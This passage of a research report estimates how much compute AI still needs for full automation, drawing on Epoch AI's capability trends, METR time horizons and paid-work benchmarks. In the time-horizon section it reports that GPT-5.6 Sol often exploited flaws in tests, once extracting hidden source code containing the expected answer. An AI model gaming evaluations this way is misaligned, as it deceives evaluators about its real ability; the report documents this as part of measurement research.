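|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses are comparable only within a company. At each company, loss barely changed while ability rose substantially. Better pretraining contributed very little to o3's lead over GPT-4o, whichever model OpenAI used as o3's base. The identical losses of the Claude models support Epoch AI's decision to treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its predecessor with more training.

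GPT-4.5 makes a rough conversion into OOMs possible, because OpenAI improved it mainly by pretraining a larger model. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at possibly 3 × 10^26. If GPT-4o took between one and two times as much compute as GPT-4, then GPT-4.5 took 0.9 to 1.2 OOMs more than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. At 8.5 to 11.4 points per OOM, the gains come to:

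- Claude 3.7 Sonnet over the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.7 to 0.9 OOMs
- o1 over GPT-4o: 1.4 to 1.8 OOMs
- o3 over GPT-4o: 1.9 to 2.6 OOMs

This calculation depends on a single pair of models, and if GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently, all three estimated gains are too high. The estimates still fit Epoch AI's range fairly well, and they suggest that the gain was still growing between o1 and o3, so a tenfold figure describes only the earliest reasoning models.

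### Thinking time as a substitute for training

Epoch AI used the Claude models to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking, since users can switch extended thinking on and off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each accounts for a factor of about 3, or half an order of magnitude. A strict count of effective compute would include only the factor from training.

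Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer, which is 1 to 1.3 OOMs more run-time compute. So each OOM of training compute saved required about 2 to 2.6 OOMs more at run time, close to the exchange rate of 2 that GATE assumes by default. This is some support for that assumption, although it comes from one model and a few benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning may be an inefficient way to use compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing scores on a mathematics competition. About 100 times more thinking raised the score from around 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from around 33 to 66 percent. Ord concluded that matching the effect of 100 times more thinking would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference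 cost burden?* (2026) that the charts contain few points and no numbers on the compute axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a small part of the cost, and better methods can make the curve much steeper. Epoch AI agreed with Ord that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, but noted that it also makes some tasks possible that no amount of thinking would have allowed before.

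The cost of thinking matters for Davidson's thresholds, which count AI as readily able to perform a task only if using it would be profitable. A model that needs $50,000 worth of thinking to do a $5,000 job fails this test. But the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (word fragments) to solve 27 percent of the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost about a third as much in total, despite a higher price per token. That is equivalent to about a 5-fold fall in cost per year. If costs fell 10-fold a year, the $50,000 job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two, so high running costs would delay its automation by a year or two. Costs may fall more slowly for real work than for benchmarks, because small models trained to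 imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks.

### Testing for acceleration

The compute-equivalent gain compares models at one moment and does not show whether progress afterwards was faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for faster progress on four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, and METR's measure of the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate.

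Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Another used separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, and a third was a line with a single bend at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved upwards, from a slight logarithmic acceleration through quadratic, power-law and exponential growth to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI compared them by fitting each curve to the data up to a certain date, measuring how well it predicted the next six months, and repeating the test with later dates. A flexible curve that follows past data closely but forecasts badly does poorly on this test.

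Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted scores best. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose 2 to 3 times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. That benchmark allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the settings developers had been training for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

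Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The test also cannot separate the effect of heavier reinforcement learning from that of longer thinking, because developers introduced both within the same few months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change in the ECI's trend at April 2024, when growth rose by 90 percent. That was some months before o1 came out, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else was already speeding progress up.

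### Algorithms and the size of training runs

Efficiency gains appear to have improved recent models more than larger training runs did, at least at Anthropic. Kaplan disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new records, as Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. That compute figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic that backslashN (2026) relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong. One reply there pointed out that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress was the main source of growth in ability in recent years.

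If GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2022, a record-setting 2026 model that took less than 10^26 used less than five times as much compute. At the rerun's growth rate of 4-fold a year, it would have used about 250 times as much. This compares models from two companies, and Anthropic may be unusual. Figures for training runs also leave out the compute that developers spend on experiments and generating data. Kaplan still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

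Estimates of yearly efficiency gains have also risen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts them at about 6-fold, compared with the 3-fold that the rerun took from Epoch AI's earlier work. With physical compute growing 4-fold a year, effective compute would then grow 24-fold a year, or 1.4 OOMs, and cross Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs in 2.9 years. If training runs stopped growing and only the 6-fold gain continued, the crossing would take 5.1 years. The rerun's estimate of 3.7 years falls between these two.

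The yearly efficiency gain from new algorithms depends on the size of the training run, because some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026) gave an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the next. The better model would have taken 10^26 FLOP with the old algorithms, so the efficiency gain seems to be about 3.3-fold. But in a run of only 10^25 FLOP, the new algorithms might only match what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guessed that companies calculate the gain at the larger scale, and that rumours of 10-fold yearly gains come from this method. A somewhat lower figure is therefore appropriate for forecasts in which training runs stop growing.

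### A one-time gain or a faster rate

Whether the faster progress will last depends partly on how much further developers can expand reinforcement learning. If it uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a developer can scale it up 100-fold while only roughly doubling total training compute. After that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total training compute unless pretraining's share shrinks. On this argument, the switch to reasoning models produced a burst of progress that will fade once developers have made that 100-fold increase.

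*Slowdown After 2028* gave another reason to expect the gains to run out, which was that reinforcement learning might mostly draw out abilities a model already had from pretraining. In one experiment, reasoning models beat their base models when each had a few attempts at a problem, but the base models did better when both had many. The base models pulled ahead at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark, and more training did not raise that number. If this held in general, pretraining would limit what reinforcement learning could achieve.

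Later evidence counts against a low ceiling on the gains from reasoning methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from work done after pretraining. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample, and Ord suspected that the lack of change was an artefact of the measurement. If the figures are right, reinforcement learning and longer thinking kept producing gains for more than a year after o1.

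Even so, the faster rate may not be permanent, because a steady rise would also appear while reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining. The data for 2026 are harder to interpret because pretraining has begun to improve quickly again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Measured ability did not speed up as much. One possible explanation is that the contribution from reinforcement learning had started to shrink just as pretraining picked up; another is that the relation between loss and ability had changed. The surge in pretraining might also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) attributed it to two years of delayed research that OpenAI put into use all at once.

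Anthropic's progress sped up later than OpenAI's, and the cause is disputed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted before publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised METR's estimate that ability had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that Anthropic had also given its researchers much more compute, and that counting this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to less than half.

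In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) proposed a simpler explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024 and then stayed about constant, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's rate doubled only once, so the leading edge of the field did not double in speed twice. Large-scale reinforcement learning could therefore have caused both doublings. If it did, the faster rate would last, but there is no reason to expect another doubling. If AI's help with research caused Anthropic's acceleration instead, the rate could keep rising.

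The evidence fits a faster rate lasting about two years better than a single jump. It is unknown whether the faster rate will continue once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, partly because companies rarely publish that share. Developers probably still had the physical capacity for larger training runs in 2026, although they have other uses for it. *Slowdown After 2028* projected that one of OpenAI's data centres would be able to train a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP that year, 40 times the limit that most of the new Claude models stayed under.

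### What a uniform gain does to the compute gap

A method that makes training ten times more efficient for every cognitive task takes 1 OOM off the remaining distance. It doesn't change the compute gap, because both ends are measured against the algorithms of a fixed base year. The table applies this to Davidson's central requirement, using a starting system at 10^27 effective FLOP and the rerun's growth rate of 12-fold a year. It treats the doubled rate of progress on the ECI as twice as many OOMs gained each year.

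| Effect of reasoning methods | Compute gap (OOMs) | Remaining distance (OOMs) | Years to cross the gap | Years to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| One-time tenfold gain | 4 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Lasting doubling of the pace | 4 | 9 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Both | 4 | 8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

A one-time gain brings the date of full automation forward by less than a year, while a lasting doubling of the pace halves the time remaining. Forecasts therefore depend much more on how long the faster pace will last, which is disputed, than on whether o1 was worth 5 or 20 times its training compute.

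The rerun's remaining distance of 5.3 OOMs is based on a judgement of what share of research tasks systems such as o1 could already do. That judgement included their reasoning abilities, so subtracting another OOM for reasoning would count those abilities twice.

The assumption that every task gains equally is also doubtful, because the measured gains are largest in mathematics and programming. If reasoning methods cut the physical compute needed for the easiest fifth of tasks tenfold but did not reduce it for the hardest, the gap between the two requirements would grow from 4 OOMs to 5.

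## What growing task lengths say about the compute still needed

Programming is one of the fields where reasoning methods helped most, and it has the best data on how long a task AI can finish. METR measures this by a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. The longest horizons grew from about two hours in early 2025 to about a working week in November 2026. If task length rises steadily with training compute, forecasters can calculate how much more compute longer tasks would take. The simplest conversion implies that month-long tasks need about 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute than 16-hour tasks, and year-long tasks about 3 OOMs more. These figures estimate the remaining distance for software only, and are much less informative about the compute gap.

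### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all from software and AI research. One of the shortest takes a person about 3 seconds and consists of picking out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. The measurement has three steps:

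1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 21 tasks without such times, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves.
2. Each AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores the result as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer.

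The curve is

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50 percent.

Because the horizon marks 50 percent success, agents fail at many shorter tasks and succeed at some longer ones. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent success were 4 to 6 times shorter than at 50 percent. With a ratio of 5, the same curve gives an agent about a 12 percent chance of completing a task ten times as long as its horizon. Horizons measure how long tasks take humans, and the agent may need much less time.

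### The record up to late 2026

GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025. Over that period, horizons doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240). Most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, so METR added longer ones in January 2026 in Time Horizon 1.1. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts the doubling time for recent models on the new tasks at 3 to 4 months, depending on the starting date of the trend. This means growth rose from 3.3-fold a year to about 10-fold.

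METR soon ran short of long tasks again. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

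OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has no reliable figure at all, because it often exploited flaws in the tests. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways and considered none of the results robust:

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
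| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than 40 hours.

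The trend is more certain than any single horizon. If METR chose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, but the growth rate hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, while horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the harder tasks went to more skilled people, but the reanalysis did not test this.

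Small numbers of tasks also limit the precision of earlier results. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that most of the progress in 2025 was between 1 and 4 hours, a range with only 14 tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) infers task difficulty from models' results, so it can extend the trend without new human timings. It found a longer doubling time of about 6 months.

### From hours to orders of magnitude

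Plotting METR's early horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, both on logarithmic scales, gives a rough straight line with a slope of 0.69. Ten times more training compute goes with tasks about 5 times longer (10^0.69 ≈ 5). To get from a horizon of h₁ to one of h₂ then takes

OOMs of training compute = log(h₂ ÷ h₁) ÷ 0.69

METR counts a working month as 167 hours. That is about ten times Mythos Preview's 16 hours, so reaching it takes 1.02 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 1.5 OOMs of compute. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long as 16 hours and takes 2.10 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 3 OOMs. Starting from a working week of 40 hours, a month takes 0.9 OOMs and a year takes 2.5.

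The slope combines the effects of larger training runs and better methods. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B took about as much compute to train as GPT-3.5 but can do much longer tasks, because its developers had better algorithms and data by then. A training run ten times larger with unchanged methods should therefore lengthen tasks less than fivefold. The slope also depends on which models are included. With only GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it falls to 0.51, or 3.2 times longer tasks per OOM, and the distances from 16 hours rise to 2 and 4.1 OOMs.

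These OOMs are of physical compute, while the compute gap and the remaining distance are in effective compute. If physical compute grows 4-fold a year and effective compute 12-fold, each OOM of physical compute corresponds to about 1.8 OOMs of effective compute. The distance to tasks that take a working month is then 2.6 effective OOMs instead of 1.5 physical ones, and the distance to tasks that take a working year is 5.4 instead of 3.

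Another way to make the conversion is to divide the yearly growth of horizons by the yearly growth of effective compute, both in OOMs. This directly gives the slope in OOMs of horizon per OOM of effective compute. The table does this for METR's two trends, using both the older estimate of growth in effective compute (12-fold a year) and the newer one (24-fold).

| Basis of the conversion | Lengthening of tasks per effective OOM | 16 hours to a working month (OOMs) | 16 hours to a working year (OOMs) |
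|---|---|---|---|
| Line through all models, converted to effective compute | 2.4 times | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Horizons 3.3-fold a year, compute 12-fold | 3.0 times | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Horizons 10-fold a year, compute 24-fold | 5.3 times | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Horizons 10-fold a year, compute 12-fold | 8.4 times | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The last row is probably too optimistic because it includes the gains from reasoning methods in the growth of horizons but leaves much of their contribution out of effective compute. The third row is more consistent, and its results happen to be close to the 1.5 and 3 OOMs from the simplest conversion.

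The conversion doesn't change the date if both trends continue. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows from a working week to a working month in a little over 7 months, or by the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate from the older trend was the middle of 2029.

### Whether the relation survives reinforcement learning

A simple model explains why task length might rise steadily with compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a task as n independent steps, each of which fails with probability ε. The agent completes all of them with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to 50 percent gives

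n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

An agent that fails at 1 percent of steps has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that fails at 0.1 percent has a horizon of about 690. Error rates tend to fall as a power of training compute, so the horizon rises as a power of compute and forms a straight line on logarithmic scales. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that such a line was reasonably accurate over about 4 orders of magnitude, although it inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

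The model doesn't account for an agent's ability to notice a mistake and try something else. Kwa and colleagues examined samples of failed runs and found that GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, compared with only 2 of 32 for o1. Recovering from errors lengthens the horizon even if the agent makes them just as often.

In December 2026, METR researchers proposed a similar hypothesis to explain why the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss had not brought equally fast gains in measured ability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they think models also differ in how well they use additional output, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark results even when pretraining barely changes.

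Reinforcement learning therefore probably changed the relation between compute and task length. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7, horizons are about 10 times longer than they would otherwise have been. *METR Time Horizons* observed that developers achieved this without increasing their compute any faster than before. At the older rate of 3 times longer tasks per effective OOM, the extra factor of 10 would have taken about 2.1 OOMs. This is more than the 1 OOM gain that Epoch AI attributed to the first reasoning models, but it fits the 1.9 to 2.6 OOMs that OpenAI's own measurements suggest for o3.

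A relation fitted to models from before 2024 thus overstates the compute that longer tasks require, unless effective compute includes the gain from reasoning. A relation fitted to the years since then understates it if that gain was temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the seven-month doubling time would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable part of the compute budget. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no such slowdown yet.

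Some evidence suggests that reliability grew more slowly. A commenter on the post noticed that horizons at 80 percent success had risen quickly up to o3 and then returned to their earlier pace, while the 50 percent horizon kept rising quickly. Opus 4.6 fit the slower trend. The difference could be due to noise in the 50 percent figures, as some METR staff suspected.

Reinforcement learning also did not produce the sudden jump in task length that some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring 8-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

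### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

An AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length might never fall to a 50 percent success rate, in which case its horizon would be infinite, as Kwa and colleagues noted. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so for such an AI ever to arrive, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. People who expect this argue that a two-month project takes largely the same skills as a one-month project, such as planning and correcting one's course, so each doubling would require less additional ability than the last.

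This argument greatly changes the estimate of the compute needed. Suppose tasks become 5.3 times longer per effective OOM, so that the next doubling takes 0.42 OOMs, and each later doubling takes a fixed fraction less than the one before. All future doublings together then take a finite number of OOMs, equal to 0.42 divided by that fraction.

| Reduction per doubling | 16 hours to a working month (OOMs) | 16 hours to a working year (OOMs) | Infinite horizon (OOMs) |
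|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 2.9 | Out of reach |
| 5 percent | 1.3 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| 10 percent | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 15 percent | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The assumption hardly affects the compute estimated for month-long tasks, but depending on it, an infinite horizon is 3 orders of magnitude of compute away, 8 orders of magnitude away, or unreachable. Measurement errors as large as those for Opus 4.6 make a 5 percent reduction indistinguishable from a 10 percent one.

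So far the data give little support to strong versions of the idea that task horizons grow faster than exponentially. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve that reached 4 hours at 80 percent success by the end of that year. In August 2025, *tdko's shortform* pointed out that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes, up from 20 for the best earlier models. Horizons did start to double faster around 2024, but the doubling time has since stayed at about 3 to 4 months. A single speed-up followed by steady growth looks more like the effect of a new training method than like a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

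Part of the apparent change of pace may also come from using human time as the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. For time horizons to grow faster than exponentially without faster progress in ability, difficulty would have to flatten in a similar way among tasks that take weeks or months, and METR has had very few of those.

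An infinite horizon may also be the wrong standard, because people fail at long tasks too. In METR's original study, 286 of the 558 human attempts at the two sets of longer tasks succeeded. An AI exactly as reliable as these people would probably also have a finite 50 percent horizon, but it could still replace them. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises AI horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

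### Which horizon would amount to full automation

Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their reference point for two reasons. Richard Ngo, a writer on AI, had argued that an AI able to beat most experts who are given a month could also write large applications and make new scientific discoveries. New employees also take about a month to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might learn a job's context as a person does. But Kwa and colleagues did not equate a one-month horizon on software tasks with general intelligence, and a 50 percent success rate would be too low for much paid work.

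A stricter standard for full automation requires much more compute. If each OOM of effective compute lets AI complete tasks 5.3 times longer, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 adds 0.8 to 1.1 OOMs. METR could not confidently measure success rates as high as 95 percent. In the simple model of independent steps, the horizon at 99 percent success is 69 times shorter than at 50 percent, which adds 2.5 OOMs. Requiring AI to complete a century of human work rather than a month adds another 4.2 OOMs, slightly more than Davidson's entire compute gap.

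Horizons are even less informative about the gap itself. Davidson's thresholds are shares of paid work, and nobody knows which horizon corresponds to 20 percent of it. Four OOMs of effective compute lengthen the horizon by a factor of 35 to 5,000, depending on how compute is converted into horizon length. If AI reached the 20 percent threshold at a horizon of 16 hours, full automation 4 OOMs later could come at a horizon between 560 hours (about three working months) and 80,000 hours (a 40-year career).

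### Software tasks and other cognitive work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that scores the result. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, AI did worse on the messier ones. But its performance improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

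The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR gave some real problems from its own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. To replace a worker who already knows the job, an AI may need a horizon 5 to 18 times longer than METR's figures suggest, which would add 1.0 to 1.7 OOMs to the compute needed.

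If messiness and missing context only shorten the horizon by a constant factor, they add a limited amount to the growth still needed. If they also slow the horizon's growth, each further increase takes more compute. METR's 2025 result supports a constant factor, but newer evidence raises doubts. Some tasks in the November 2026 update called for judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By contrast, AI can already handle far longer software projects than its headline horizons suggest when the results are easy to check.

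The largest reported difference comes from work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own employees' use of AI. At 80 percent success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

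Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so some of the difference may come from that step. Critics also objected that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. But even a much smaller difference would matter. Naam's figures imply an internal horizon at OpenAI of about 12 minutes, and a working year is 10,000 times longer. If tasks get 5.3 times longer per OOM of effective compute, reaching a horizon of a working year would take 5.5 OOMs from 12 minutes, compared with 2.9 from 16 hours. It would take more if horizons in real work do grow more slowly.

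## How much cognitive work AI can already do

Time horizons measure the length of tasks AI can finish, while Davidson's thresholds measure the share of all paid cognitive work it can do. His compute gap starts at 20 percent. AI probably hasn't reached that level yet, so full automation probably needs more additional compute than the gap alone. Tests built from paid work support estimates that AI can already do work accounting for about 3 to 25 percent of US wages, depending on how strictly one interprets the results.

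Nobody has checked, task by task, whether organisations could profitably hand the work to AI within a year, as Davidson's "readily automate" test requires. The closest substitutes are three tests in which AI attempts the kind of work people are paid to do.

### Three tests built from paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work. It includes the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 percent of US output, and within them the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. Workers in these 44 occupations, which include compliance officers, film editors and estate agents, earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied the files needed to do them. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing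 which is which.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) from 240 complete projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. The AI receives the brief and the input files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The projects took people 29 hours on average, compared with 7 to 9 hours for GDPval's tasks.

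Epoch AI tested models on five kinds of task that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The score is the share of requirements met on a checklist that would also apply to an employee. Only a score of 100 percent means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

| Test | Work sampled | Standard for success | Best reported result |
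|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations | An expert rates the AI's work as equal to or better than a professional's | 84.9% of tasks (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| RLI | Freelance projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories | A reasonable client would accept the work | 15.8% of projects (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| Epoch AI's test | Five kinds of task at one research organisation | The work meets every requirement for an employee | 65% of requirements, with no task fully met (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

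Scores on the first two tests have risen quickly. When OpenAI published GDPval in 2025, the best result was 47.6 percent, for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives the current figure. The best RLI result rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 15.8 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that some of this rise comes from a better set-up. The newer agents can operate more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI criticises each project until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. The budget also rose, from $30 a project originally to $150 for Fable 5.

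Newer models have not clearly improved on these results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives no GDPval score. On a version of the test adapted by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer the newer model's work about 44 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra took about half as many steps per task, so it may have scored lower because it stopped too early.

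### Why one model scores 85 percent and 6 percent

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9 percent of GDPval's tasks but completed only 6.3 percent of RLI's projects. Much of this difference arises because GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, while many RLI projects require 3D modelling, video or audio software. For one RLI project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and had no surface textures.

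GDPval also helps the AI by putting all the context a task needs in the prompt, whereas employees often have to find out what their manager wants and where the data are. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 percent of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

Neither test covers a whole job. GDPval leaves out physical work, communication between people, proprietary software and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. An occupation needed only 60 percent of its tasks to be digital to qualify, so up to 40 percent of the work may fall outside the test for that reason alone. RLI leaves out direct contact with clients, such as customer service and tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to appear, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Epoch AI's tasks come from a single small employer,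 and it has not published what share of staff time they take up.

RLI probably underestimates how much work AI can do across the economy. Animation and 3D design make up a much larger share of the test than of total wages. The test also omits back-end programming, which AI does well, because the evaluators could not easily judge it on their web platform. GDPval's occupations are closer to the economy's mix of office work, but meeting its standard of success is further from replacing a worker.

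Even tests of the same work can give different results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from the software company Zapier. Artificial Analysis measured 69 percent for the same model with its own version of the test.

RLI also undermines the use of time horizons to estimate AI's share of paid work. METR's horizons rest on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, but on RLI, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A horizon of a working week in software is therefore weak evidence of what share of remote work AI could do.

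### From separate tasks to whole jobs

A high success rate on separate tasks overstates what AI could take over if someone still has to check the results. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the time needed when an expert tries the AI first and redoes the work if it isn't good enough:

expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

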